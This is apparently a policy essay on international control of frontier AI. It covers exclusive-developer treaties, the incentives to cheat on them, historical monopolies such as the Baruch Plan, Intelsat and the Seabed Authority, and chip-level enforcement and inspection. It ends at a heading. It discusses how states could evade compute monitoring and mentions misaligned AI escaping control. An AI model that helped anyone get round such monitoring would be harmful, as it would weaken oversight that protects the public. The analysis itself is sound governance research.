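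Forethought proposes that the United States keep most of the control. It would also share the cost with allies, recruit people who might refuse to work for a purely American project, and get first claim on the best chips. The allies could press the United States to accept by threatening to withhold chip-printing machines, sell them to China, or start their own AGI project. Only one company, based in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced of these machines. Forethought thinks the United States is much more likely to accept if its leaders believe that AI could soon improve itself very rapidly, but that they probably won't believe this.

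The terms that appeal to the United States would make the project hard to sell to China. China could buy shares, but the United States would outvote all the other members combined. Forethought admits that its plan is less likely to include China than a UN-led project, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (dw2, 2024) treats both countries' membership as essential for that reason. MIRI's draft solves this problem by giving China an equal veto, but the United States would have to accept parity with a country it is ahead of.

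MIRI imagines the two governments working up to such a treaty in stages. They would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels and warn each other of large training runs, and only later test inspection methods and negotiate limits. The incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 fits among the early steps.

### What holdouts gain

A country that stays outside the agreement can benefit from everyone else's restraint. According to MIRI, it could hire AI researchers whose work has become illegal at home, and its companies could undercut competitors that have to pay for compliance. Members might secretly move forbidden projects there. Even a harmless holdout costs the members money, because they have to watch it. Companies in undecided countries would also lobby their governments not to join.

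But most countries could do little with these advantages without chips. American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and three firms in South Korea and the United States dominate production of the special memory they need. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, a country that stayed out would have almost no way to replace its chips as they wore out. A country that already owned a great many chips could still use these advantages, and MIRI considers it vital that such countries join.

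Side payments, such as profits, supervised computing time or help with the cost of inspections, make joining more attractive. There is less to offer under a strict ban than under an exclusive developer. dw2 argues that countries will give up their AI ambitions more readily if limited AI keeps producing useful things to share, and that halting all improvement would make the promise of shared benefits hard to believe.

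Sanctions penalise states that stay out, but they don't always succeed. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions from most of the world. Threats of force might stop a determined state when sanctions can't, but an attack on a nuclear power's data centre could start a war, and the control regime would then have caused a catastrophe itself.

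### When does cheating pay?

Secret cheating by a member is harder to deal with than open refusal. Suppose two rival states have signed an agreement, and each can either keep it or run a secret project. On an illustrative scale from 0 to 10, each state gets 6 if both keep the agreement. Without an agreement, both would race and each would get 3. If one state's secret project finishes before anyone finds it, the cheater gets 10 and the other state gets 0. If inspectors find it in time, the agreement breaks down. The other state then gets 3, as in a race, and the cheater gets 2 because of sanctions.

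Let p be the chance that the project finishes undetected. Cheating is worth 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p, on average. This is more than 6 whenever p is above one half, so the agreement is stable only if inspectors would catch most secret projects before they finished. That depends on the inspectors' chance of finding a project each month and on how many months the project takes.

| Chance of detection each month | Value of cheating, 24-month project | Value of cheating, 12-month project |
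|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| 5% | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 4.3 |

If a secret project takes two years and inspectors have a 5 percent chance of detecting it each month, both states do best to keep the agreement. If better methods cut the project to one year, the same monthly chance of detection is no longer high enough to deter them from breaking it.

Poor detection can also prevent the agreement from forming. If cheating has a 2 percent chance of being detected each month and the project takes two years, an honest state whose rival cheats can expect a score of about 1.2, compared with 3 if it races. A government that expects cheating therefore stays out, even if it would have complied itself. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* makes this argument against agreements that rely on inspecting separate national projects, and uses it to support pooling the computers.

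Incentives can partly make up for weak detection. If sanctions lower a caught cheater's score from 2 to 0, cheating is worthwhile only when p, the chance that it succeeds, exceeds 60 percent. If a side payment instead raises the score for mutual compliance from 6 to 8, p has to exceed 75 percent. The payment deters more because a cheater loses it whether or not they are caught, while sanctions affect only those who are caught. But if the cheater can keep collecting the payment until the project is found, the score for successful cheating rises to 12 and the threshold falls to 60 percent. Members should therefore receive much of their reward after inspectors have had time to find violations.

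The scores also assume that success doesn't destroy the winner. The draft agreement argues that a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to make governments stop. Suppose a cheater believes that success carries a 10 percent risk of destroying it, and scores destruction as 0. Cheating is then worthwhile when p is above 57 percent, only a slightly higher threshold than before. The believed risk would have to reach 40 percent before cheating stopped being worthwhile at any value of p. A government that fears destruction more than these scores reflect would give up at a lower risk, but a risk high enough to persuade leaders to sign may still not stop them from cheating.

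Violations may not be detected quickly. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while running a secret weapons programme of about 40,000 people. According to *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, Western intelligence didn't realise the programme was about ten times larger than estimated until defectors revealed it. Detection also does little to deter further violations if nobody is willing to act on it. After Syria broke its chemical weapons commitments, Russia vetoed action in the UN Security Council.

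### What would make the body hard to leave?

If an exclusive developer becomes self-entrenching, it will most likely be because its members depend on its services. After 20 years, hospitals, factories and government offices might run on models that only the developer could supply, and a country that left would immediately lose access to them. The scientific results that the consortium would share first would do little to hold it together, because a member that has received the formula for a new drug can keep making the drug after it leaves. Dependence also deters open withdrawal more than secret cheating, since a cheater keeps its access until someone catches it.

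The developer's growing technical lead might help too. If it kept improving its models while everyone else made no progress, a country that broke away would start further behind each year and would be unlikely to overtake it. The developer might also use its lead to build better defences and better tools for finding secret projects. But a breakaway country could be dangerous without overtaking the developer. It would only have to reach the level at which AI can escape control, and that level doesn't depend on the size of the developer's lead. A larger lead would also make the developer's weights more valuable to steal, and a single theft could wipe out decades of lead. The consortium's laboratory might not gain much of a lead in any case, because it would move so cautiously.

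Closing rival projects would disperse their teams, and practical skill would fade as people retired or moved to other work. Relatively few people have that skill: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and quotes the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory as saying in 2025 that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with the computing budget for a frontier model. Expertise would fade less with a single developer than under a complete ban, because the developer has to keep training new experts, any of whom might later work for a government that wanted to break away. Published papers and existing AI models would remain in either case. If those models can do much of the research themselves, losing the human teams would matter far less.

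Control of chip supplies may weaken over time. It is strongest at first, when a few companies in a few friendly countries make all the chips, but exclusion gives outsiders a reason to build their own industry, and China is already doing so. Side payments don't entrench the body either if a new government has to win another budget vote to fund them.

Strict voting rules would not necessarily help either. If every change needs consensus, no single government can loosen the limits, but any one of them can also block the others from tightening the limits when training becomes cheaper. The United States and the Soviet Union also promised unlimited duration in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations.

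## What became of earlier plans for international monopolies?

Governments have tried before to give one international body control of a technology or resource. The 1946 proposal for nuclear energy is the closest match to an exclusive AI developer, because its designers also wanted to prevent a catastrophe, but it never got beyond negotiation. The satellite communications monopoly, created in 1964 to provide good telephone service, lasted about twenty years. The deep-sea minerals body, written into law in 1982, still exists, but the mining company meant to be central to it had not mined anything by 2025.

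### One owner for the dangerous parts of the atom

In early 1946 five consultants to the US State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, spent seven weeks working out how the world could control atomic energy. They first tried to design an inspection system but gave up. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), they concluded unanimously that a ban on atomic weapons backed only by inspection offered no security. The report is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the two men who chaired the committees involved.

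Most of the steps in making reactor fuel and bomb material are nearly the same, so an inspector would have to judge a government's intentions. A single uranium separation plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want the job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and they could not look for a factory that used a principle they had never heard of. The consultants thought rivalry was worse than any of these problems. As long as nations could run dangerous plants, each would suspect the others, and that suspicion would give them a reason to cheat.

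They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the dangerous activities. It would control all uranium and thorium deposits, run the mines, refineries and plants that produce bomb material, and be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives. Nations and companies could do the rest under licence, including running research reactors, making medical isotopes and eventually operating power stations. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, supposedly useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that such denaturing is not technically possible, although experts at the time believed it was.

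Ownership would make inspection much easier. Any uranium mine that the Authority did not run would be illegal whatever its purpose, so inspectors would only have to find it. Since every known route to a bomb started with uranium, they could concentrate on one raw material. The consultants expected new discoveries to change which work was dangerous and which was safe, so they wanted the Authority to do enough research to learn of such discoveries first.

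They also planned for the Authority's collapse, which few current AI proposals do in any detail. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a "strategic balance". International guards could never hold a plant against the country it stood in. But if one country seized the plants on its soil, the others could seize the plants on theirs, and the first would gain little.

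This arrangement would have shortened the path to a bomb for every country that hosted one of the Authority's plants. The American delegate who took the plan to the United Nations estimated that a country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but only 12 months if it seized a plant, and less if it had prepared in secret. Forethought's plan to place half of an AI project's computing capacity outside the United States has the same drawback. The balance would also give less protection for AI, because two countries that each seized a frontier data centre would be back in the race that the regime was supposed to end, whereas two that each seized a nuclear plant might deter each other.

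### Sanctions, the veto and the order of events

According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants had left out enforcement because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan, added it. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked for penalties fixed in advance for offences such as seizing a plant or separating bomb material without a licence. The five great powers could normally veto action by the UN Security Council, but Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a violator. He argued that a country that broke the agreement might have a bomb before the others had finished debating.

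Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered with a proposal that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, and only then work out how to check compliance. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

The two plans differed most in who had to take a risk first. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium and let the United States keep making bombs until a later stage. Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union held only two cards, the state of its research and the size of its uranium reserves, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States before any inspections. The committee that supervised the consultants estimated that even the information needed to debate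 the plan might save a capable country up to a year on a five-year bomb project.

On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in the *New York Herald Tribune*. The vote could not put the plan into effect, because the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the plan failed within months.

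The veto probably mattered least, although it got most of the attention, both then and since. If a great power had broken the treaty, the only serious sanction would have been war, and no country needed the Security Council's permission for that. Several American critics made this point in 1946. Gromyko even accepted that inspectors could take everyday decisions by majority vote, and in November Stalin approved a Soviet proposal for permanent inspection bodies.

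It is doubtful that Stalin wanted an agreement at all, even though the gap seemed to be narrowing. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's cables, describes a government that wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly and therefore needed a reasonable-sounding alternative. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

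Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have shown American bombers where the Soviet plants were. Soviet officials also expected the United States to control the Authority in practice. In a later UN debate, according to a record held by the National Library of New Zealand, they described it as an international trust that the United States would dominate through its reliable voting majority. Many American officials saw no hurry. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union had only poor uranium ore and could not use it without a revolution in extraction methods, but the Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949.

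Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would not have been enough to bring nuclear weapons under international control. They think success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945, military parity between the United States and the Soviet Union, or far less conflict over Europe. They also caution that they studied only one episode, and that a single large shock could have changed its outcome.

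### Intelsat, a monopoly that worked for a while

Intelsat, the model for Forethought's project, began in 1964 with eleven countries. In an interim treaty (FCDO, 1966), they agreed to build a single global system for commercial satellite communications. The American member was a private company, COMSAT, which Congress had given the task of creating such a system with other countries' organisations (COMSAT, 1978). At first, COMSAT both held the largest share of Intelsat and managed it day to day.

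Members voted in proportion to their investment. COMSAT, the American member, started with 61 percent. New members would dilute everybody's share, but the rules kept COMSAT's from falling below 50.6 percent. Important decisions needed COMSAT's votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. The United States could therefore block any decision, but it needed some support from Europe, Canada, Japan or Australia to pass important ones.

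These terms were temporary. According to an oral history from COMSAT, the members had to hold a conference after five years to write permanent ones. The United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981) records that the permanent treaty took effect in February 1973, once two thirds of the members, holding two thirds of the investment quotas, had accepted it. It could not have done so without the United States, since COMSAT held more than half the quotas. The United States still agreed to terms that tied each member's share to its use of the system, capped any member's vote on the board at 40 percent, and moved management from COMSAT to an international staff. By the mid-1980s the American share had fallen to about a quarter.

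This is evidence for Forethought's approach, because the United States, the dominant founder, accepted a time limit on its privileges and kept to it. But it was giving up influence over telephone circuits, and its security did not depend on them.

Intelsat's monopoly was also weaker than its founders' talk of a single system suggests. Countries could run domestic satellites, and the Soviet bloc set up its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Even members could create a separate international system, though they first had to consult Intelsat about technical interference and whether the new system would cause Intelsat "significant economic harm". Intelsat could then only make a recommendation.

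In practice, Intelsat was protected from competition for some years because the United States was the only country outside the Soviet bloc that could launch a communications satellite. When France and West Germany built their own, Symphonie, the United States agreed to launch it only if they did not use it commercially. That condition helped persuade European governments to pay for their own rocket, Ariane. In 1988 an Ariane rocket launched the first satellite of PanAmSat, a private American competitor to Intelsat.

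PanAmSat had the US government's permission. In November 1984 President Reagan had declared that satellite systems separate from Intelsat were required in the national interest. The United States stayed in Intelsat and at first kept the new companies out of the public telephone network, where Intelsat earned most of its money. It relaxed that limit over the following years, while undersea fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic. In 2000 Congress passed a law pressing Intelsat to privatise. Intelsat became an ordinary company in July 2001, and a small intergovernmental body remained to protect service to countries that depended on it.

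For most members, leaving had never made sense. The rules allowed it, and COMSAT (1969) was already discussing a fair price for the shares of members that did not continue, but a country that left had no other global system to use. Each new ground station made the network more useful for everyone connected to it. For two decades, operating the system therefore strengthened the monopoly, as an exclusive AI developer's services might strengthen its own. This dependence was most effective at keeping small members in. The largest member, however, had an aerospace industry that could replace Intelsat, and its companies were asking to do so.

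The end of the monopoly brought more choice and cheaper calls. Governments had no strong reason to defend it, so its end is weak evidence of how hard they would defend a monopoly whose collapse might kill them.

### The seabed, where the main holdout never joined

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals of the deep ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction to be "the common heritage of mankind". The most valuable are thought to be potato-sized nodules containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. No country may claim the minerals, and members promise not to recognise any claim made outside the treaty. All mining needs a contract from the International Seabed Authority, which was also meant to have its own mining company, the Enterprise.

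On paper, the Enterprise had extensive privileges. A company that wanted a contract had to propose an area big enough for two mines, and the Authority would keep half for the Enterprise or for developing countries, so private applicants would do the prospecting for both halves. Applicants also had to sell the Enterprise their technology if it could not buy the equivalent on the open market. Member states would lend or guarantee the money for its first mine. A ceiling on production would protect countries that mined the same metals on land. Some years after mining began, three quarters of the members could change the system for everyone, including members that voted against the change.

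The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the Convention. Most of the companies that could do the mining were in these and a few other industrial countries, so the Authority was going to have a legal monopoly with almost nobody able to use it. In July 1994, a few months before the Convention came into force, governments rewrote the mining rules to bring the industrial countries in. The new agreement dropped the compulsory sale of technology, the production ceiling, the duty to finance the Enterprise and the power to impose later changes on a minority. The Enterprise would have to begin with joint ventures, and until it did, the Authority's secretariat would carry out the Enterprise's functions. The agreement also guaranteed the largest economy a seat on the governing council.

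Most industrial countries then joined. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate never approved membership. The other governments had therefore given up most of the Enterprise's powers without getting the country whose objections had mattered most to join.

A member of the Seabed Authority can leave with a year's notice. The United States did not have to leave, because a 1980 American law already allowed the government to license mining in international waters. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up this licensing. Within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through an American subsidiary. Its other subsidiaries, sponsored by the Pacific states of Nauru and Tonga, held exploration contracts from the Authority. The firm no longer wanted to wait for the Authority's rules on commercial mining. Nauru had used a treaty provision in 2021 to demand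 them within two years, but the Authority missed the deadline. In January 2026 the American ocean agency sped up its own process further by letting companies apply for exploration and mining together.

A company that takes this route avoids the delay and the Authority's royalties. But its title to the nodules is less secure because around 170 members have promised not to recognise it, and that could put off banks, insurers and metal buyers.

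The Authority did build some support. It has issued about thirty exploration contracts, and the holders, with Chinese ones prominent among them, have a reason to defend the system that granted them. But no country came to rely on it for metal. It mainly granted permission, and the longer that took, the better the American alternative looked. The slow and careful laboratory that Hausenloy and colleagues propose could have the same problem. If it spent ten years proving its current models safe, impatient members would lose little by leaving except access to chips.

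### What carries over to AI

These three cases cannot be used to estimate the hazard rate in the survival formula, because they are not a random sample, the nuclear body never existed, and the Enterprise never operated. They are more useful for showing where the pressure came from.

Both of the bodies that were created came under pressure from companies that wanted to do something the system discouraged, and from an American government willing to license them. That pressure arose without a hostile power or a secret programme. This should worry anyone designing a monopoly on frontier AI, where the private interests are far larger. Zaidi and Dafoe list private development as one way AI differs from early nuclear technology, which states funded and controlled. An international authority could have taken over the nuclear field in 1946, when hardly anyone had invested in it, but an exclusive AI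 developer would have to close or absorb some of the most valuable companies in the world.

AI is the harder case for other reasons too. The leaders of 1946 had seen Hiroshima, but no comparable event has shown what a misaligned AI could do. Nuclear tests are easier to detect from outside a country than training runs. A country that can retaliate after any attack gains little from more bombs, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. On the other hand, Zaidi and Dafoe thought today's great powers know each other better and have less starkly opposed interests than Truman and Stalin did.

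Some writers conclude that states should set less ambitious goals. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that one powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement, such as that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. The campaign group ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* draws the milder lesson that governments resist giving up sovereignty, and that an AI agreement should make doing so politically easier.

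Partial measures have been good enough for nuclear weapons so far, even though they leave several countries with bombs. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959, yet no country has used one in war since 1945, because a government that has a bomb can still decide not to use it. A government that trains a misaligned AI far more capable than people may not have that choice. If that fear is justified, partial measures that leave several countries able to build such systems would fail.

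Supporters of permanent control can reasonably reply that none of these bodies had automated enforcement or a decisive technical lead held by the body itself rather than by one of its members.

Automated enforcement would have helped Intelsat most. Its only defence against a rival system was a recommendation that the United States was free to ignore. If every launch had needed electronic keys from several governments, the United States could not have let PanAmSat in without the others' agreement. Licences for AI chips could work the same way. But the rockets were American, so the United States would have had to install the locks itself and give some of the keys to other governments. It would have to do much the same with AI chips, most of which American companies design.

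Automated enforcement might have made agreement less likely in 1946. Baruch already wanted punishments that no government could block, and the Soviet Union objected to this because it expected the United States to control the body imposing them. Hardware locks would not have helped the Seabed Authority unless the United States had agreed to install them on its ships.

Baruch wanted his proposed Authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge so that it could recognise misuse, but nobody ever tested the idea. Intelsat's lead came from American rockets and engineers, and it faded once Europe could launch satellites and American policy changed. An AI developer with its own staff, chips and research could keep its lead for longer, and no earlier case shows that it would lose it.

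An exclusive developer would have to get its lead from those who already have it. The consultants of 1946 admitted that their plan would speed up the end of the American monopoly, because the Authority could not do its work without American knowledge and plants. The United States wanted to hand these over in stages and give up its bombs last, but the Soviet Union would not open its territory while the bombs remained. Before an exclusive developer could start work, the United States and China would likewise have to settle whether American companies give up their models and researchers before or after inspectors have found China's chips.

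## Can tamper-resistant chips enforce the rules?

Inspectors would look for chips first, because thousands of linked chips drawing megawatts of power are harder to hide than code, data or researchers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons for regulating AI through its hardware: governments can detect the chips, deny people access to them, and count the calculations they perform.

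Tamper-resistant chips can deny access because so few firms make AI chips. Production depends on the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, three memory firms, and TSMC, which dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, see no alternative to TSMC at a comparable scale. If these firms and their governments agreed, almost every new AI chip could carry the same lock.

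The lock would mainly control training, because copies of a finished model's weights can spread undetected and run on consumer hardware, as Shavit warns in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023).

### How a chip can enforce a rule

The factory stores a secret number, called a private key, in a protected part of each chip. The chip uses this key to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a signature came from that chip, but should not be able to work out the private key. A signature therefore identifies a chip more reliably than a serial number, which anyone can copy.

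The next step is to control the firmware, the low-level code that runs the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two existing protections. With secure boot, the chip runs only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. With rollback protection, the chip stores a version number and rejects any older firmware, so the owner can't go back to a version with a known flaw.

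In attestation, a chip signs a record of the software it loads. An inspector can use this record and the developer's logs to confirm that the developer ran the declared program. But the developer can still run something else at another time, so attestation alone doesn't prevent a violation.

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. A chip in Shenzhen, for example, cannot answer a server in Singapore in less than about 17 milliseconds, the time light needs to get there and back. The chip's owner can make it seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes this method as much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. A chip's location doesn't show who is using it, though. Tech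 Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

Expiring licences, signed by the manufacturer or a regulator, add a penalty. If an operator breaks the rules, the regulator can withhold the next licence, and the chips stop working when the current one expires. The regulator doesn't have to enter the building or get a shutdown command through to the chips.

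*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests also limiting how many other chips each chip can connect to. Under that limit, small groups of chips could still be used for research or to serve customers.

All of this fails if the owner can open the chip and rewire it or read its key. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure wipes the keys as soon as it detects an intrusion, and may ruin the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

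### The main designs

Shavit's scheme is meant to establish afterwards what a chip has done. At random moments, about once every ten days in the worked example, the firmware pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The owner stores the copy, and the chip stores a hash, a short fingerprint that no altered copy would match. The timing is random because an owner who could predict it could swap in harmless weights just before each copy.

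The owner also has to keep a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights. When an inspector finds the fingerprint of a model's weights on a chip, the owner must produce the transcript of the training that led to those weights. The inspector reruns a few short stretches of the training and compares the results with the transcript. The rerun would take place on a sealed group of computers that both sides trust, so the inspector never sees the data.

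Forged transcripts are the main difficulty. Hardware noise makes two honest runs differ slightly, so the inspector has to accept an approximate match. Researchers have fooled earlier versions of this kind of check, but Shavit replies that a cheater has to submit the transcript without knowing which tests the inspector will apply. There was also no reliable way to distinguish chips training a model from chips doing other heavy work, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Ansari reports that software has since identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on owners who disguise their work.

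Other designs would block forbidden training as well as record it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working if its firmware was out of date or if it lacked a current licence where the rules required one. According to a RAND report from the same year, summarised by Ansari, Nvidia's H100 already counts its own calculations, so a licence could set a maximum. This would be the cheapest approach, but Ansari considers it the weakest against cheating, because the counters were built for debugging and firmware can access them.

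The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which would handle all data going in and out. It could certify that a model took less than an agreed number of FLOP to train without revealing the actual number. Governments could also load it with rules, and changing those rules would require several governments to sign the update. If no update arrived for about three months, the guarantee processor would block the AI chip.

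The original *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set two conditions for such a system. Nobody should be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip, even with sophisticated physical tampering, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

One guarantee processor is easier to protect than many, but it is a single point of failure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each checking for a licence. Ansari reports that 10,000 of them would take up less than 1 percent of an H100, but each would be physically exposed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the traffic on network cables, so that rival governments would not have to trust the same processor.

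### What exists in late 2026

Commercial chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the necessary features, according to CNAS. Apple uses them to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But commercial versions mostly protect a chip's owner from other people, while under an arms-control agreement the owner may be the attacker.

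Location checks have advanced the furthest. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia had built software that could show which country a chip was in. The software measures network delays, according to The Decoder, and installing it is optional for customers.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported chips to be trackable. The industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this. In November 2026 the Act was one of three chip security bills that the Senate might add to its annual defence bill.

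| Part | State of development | What a treaty would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Protected keys, signed firmware, attestation | On sale in leading AI chips | Resistance to an owner with a laboratory |
| Location checks | Optional software from Nvidia | A requirement to use them, and servers that all sides trust |
| Expiring licences | In use on some commercial hardware | A hardened version for AI chips |
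| Records of training runs | Early tools that log the software used | A check that forged records cannot pass |
| Tamper-responsive enclosures | On sale for small security devices | A version that copes with an AI chip's heat |
| Guarantee processor | A prototype that measures power use | Access to the chip's data, and control over the chip |
| Limits on total FLOP or on connections | Designs | A working prototype |

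Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms in April 2026 and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least mature. CNAS estimated that leading firms could make the security strong enough in 18 months to 4 years. Petrie and Aarne also counted the time older chips would take to become useless for frontier work, and estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start. If manufacturers started in January 2027, locked chips would replace older ones for frontier work between late 2030 and the end of 2034.

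That estimate assumes the world keeps adding computing power at the recent rate, so that new chips soon outnumber old ones. A treaty that limited chip production would slow that shift. Old chips could also be used to break a fixed limit long after they had become too slow to compete at the frontier. Governments would therefore have to move the older chips into monitored buildings, add locks to them or destroy them.

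### What a random inspection can find

Suppose a country has registered a million AI chips and is using 1 percent of them, or 10,000, for a forbidden training run. Inspectors pick 300 chips at random. Each has a 99 percent chance of not being used in the run, so the chance that none of the 300 is being used in it is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The inspectors therefore have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one misused chip.

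The necessary sample depends on the share of chips that the country misuses and hardly at all on how many it owns. To have a chance p of finding at least one misused chip when the misused share is q, inspectors have to check n chips, where

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

If the country owned ten million chips and misused 1 percent of them, 300 inspections would still give inspectors about a 95 percent chance of finding a misused chip. But if it misused only 100 chips out of a million, 300 inspections would give them a 3 percent chance, and they would need about 30,000 to reach 95 percent.

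Inspectors also have to recognise a misused chip when they examine it. If half of the misused chips show no trace of what they did, the chance of finding at least one falls from 95 percent to 78 percent. In Shavit's scheme, a chip that takes a snapshot every ten days on average has a 95 percent chance of taking at least one in a month. Allowing for the chips that take none raises the necessary sample from 299 chips to 314.

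Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could find a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its completion with 90 percent probability. This assumes ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by comparison, had 280 inspectors in 2021. For a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, as in MIRI's draft treaty, the same calculation gives about 2,300 inspectors. Catching a run before it reached the limit would take even more, because inspectors would have to detect it when it had used only a fraction of that compute.

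MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have inspectors monitor declared sites continuously rather than rely on sampling, using tamper-proof cameras and mechanisms on the chips. If the available methods could not provide enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten think a regime like this could control the chips it covers, because their power can always be cut.

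### Chips that nobody registered

The 95 percent chance of detection assumes that all the misused chips are registered. If the country keeps all 10,000 of them off the register, inspectors will find no misuse even if they check all 990,000 registered chips. If it hides 9,000 and leaves 1,000 on the register, a sample of 300 has a 26 percent chance of including at least one misused chip.

Running at full rated speed, 10,000 hidden H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in just over a day. They would draw about 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that satellites may miss data centres smaller than that. Inspectors would have to rely more on sales records, informants and intelligence services, but a small site has fewer employees and leaves fewer records. If dangerous training eventually needs less computing power, hidden sites can be even smaller.

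Any register would start with large gaps. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Another 1.1 million are probably in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to small companies and unknown owners. At least hundreds of thousands of chips have no known owner.

This problem could shrink over time. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, no more chips would go missing, and those already hidden would gradually wear out. The chance of a secret training run might then fall each year, as a lasting regime requires, but only if the tracking almost never failed.

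Current export controls often fail. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University, calls it "indisputable" that chips are reaching countries that are not allowed to have them, including China. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg account of more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, that went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. CSET recommends timed location checks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It expects these to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but also finds significant shortcomings.

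Tamper-resistant controls do not help if the customer ordering the chips can leave them out of the design. TSMC makes chips to its customers' designs, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC. A treaty would therefore have to cover what factories make as well as where finished chips go.

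Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can currently hide a factory capable of making frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. A secret factory would be more feasible if less advanced chips became good enough for dangerous training, but it would still be easier to find than a secret data centre of equivalent power.

A country with its own chip factories could also leave openly. Petrie and colleagues concede that it could go back to making unlocked chips, and that flexHEG therefore "could not bind all participants permanently". The locks would still slow its departure, because its existing data centres would be full of locked chips that might take years to replace. The other members could use that time to respond. This delay makes the arrangement partly self-entrenching, but it would be shorter for a country that already had factories and designs ready.

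### Opening the chip

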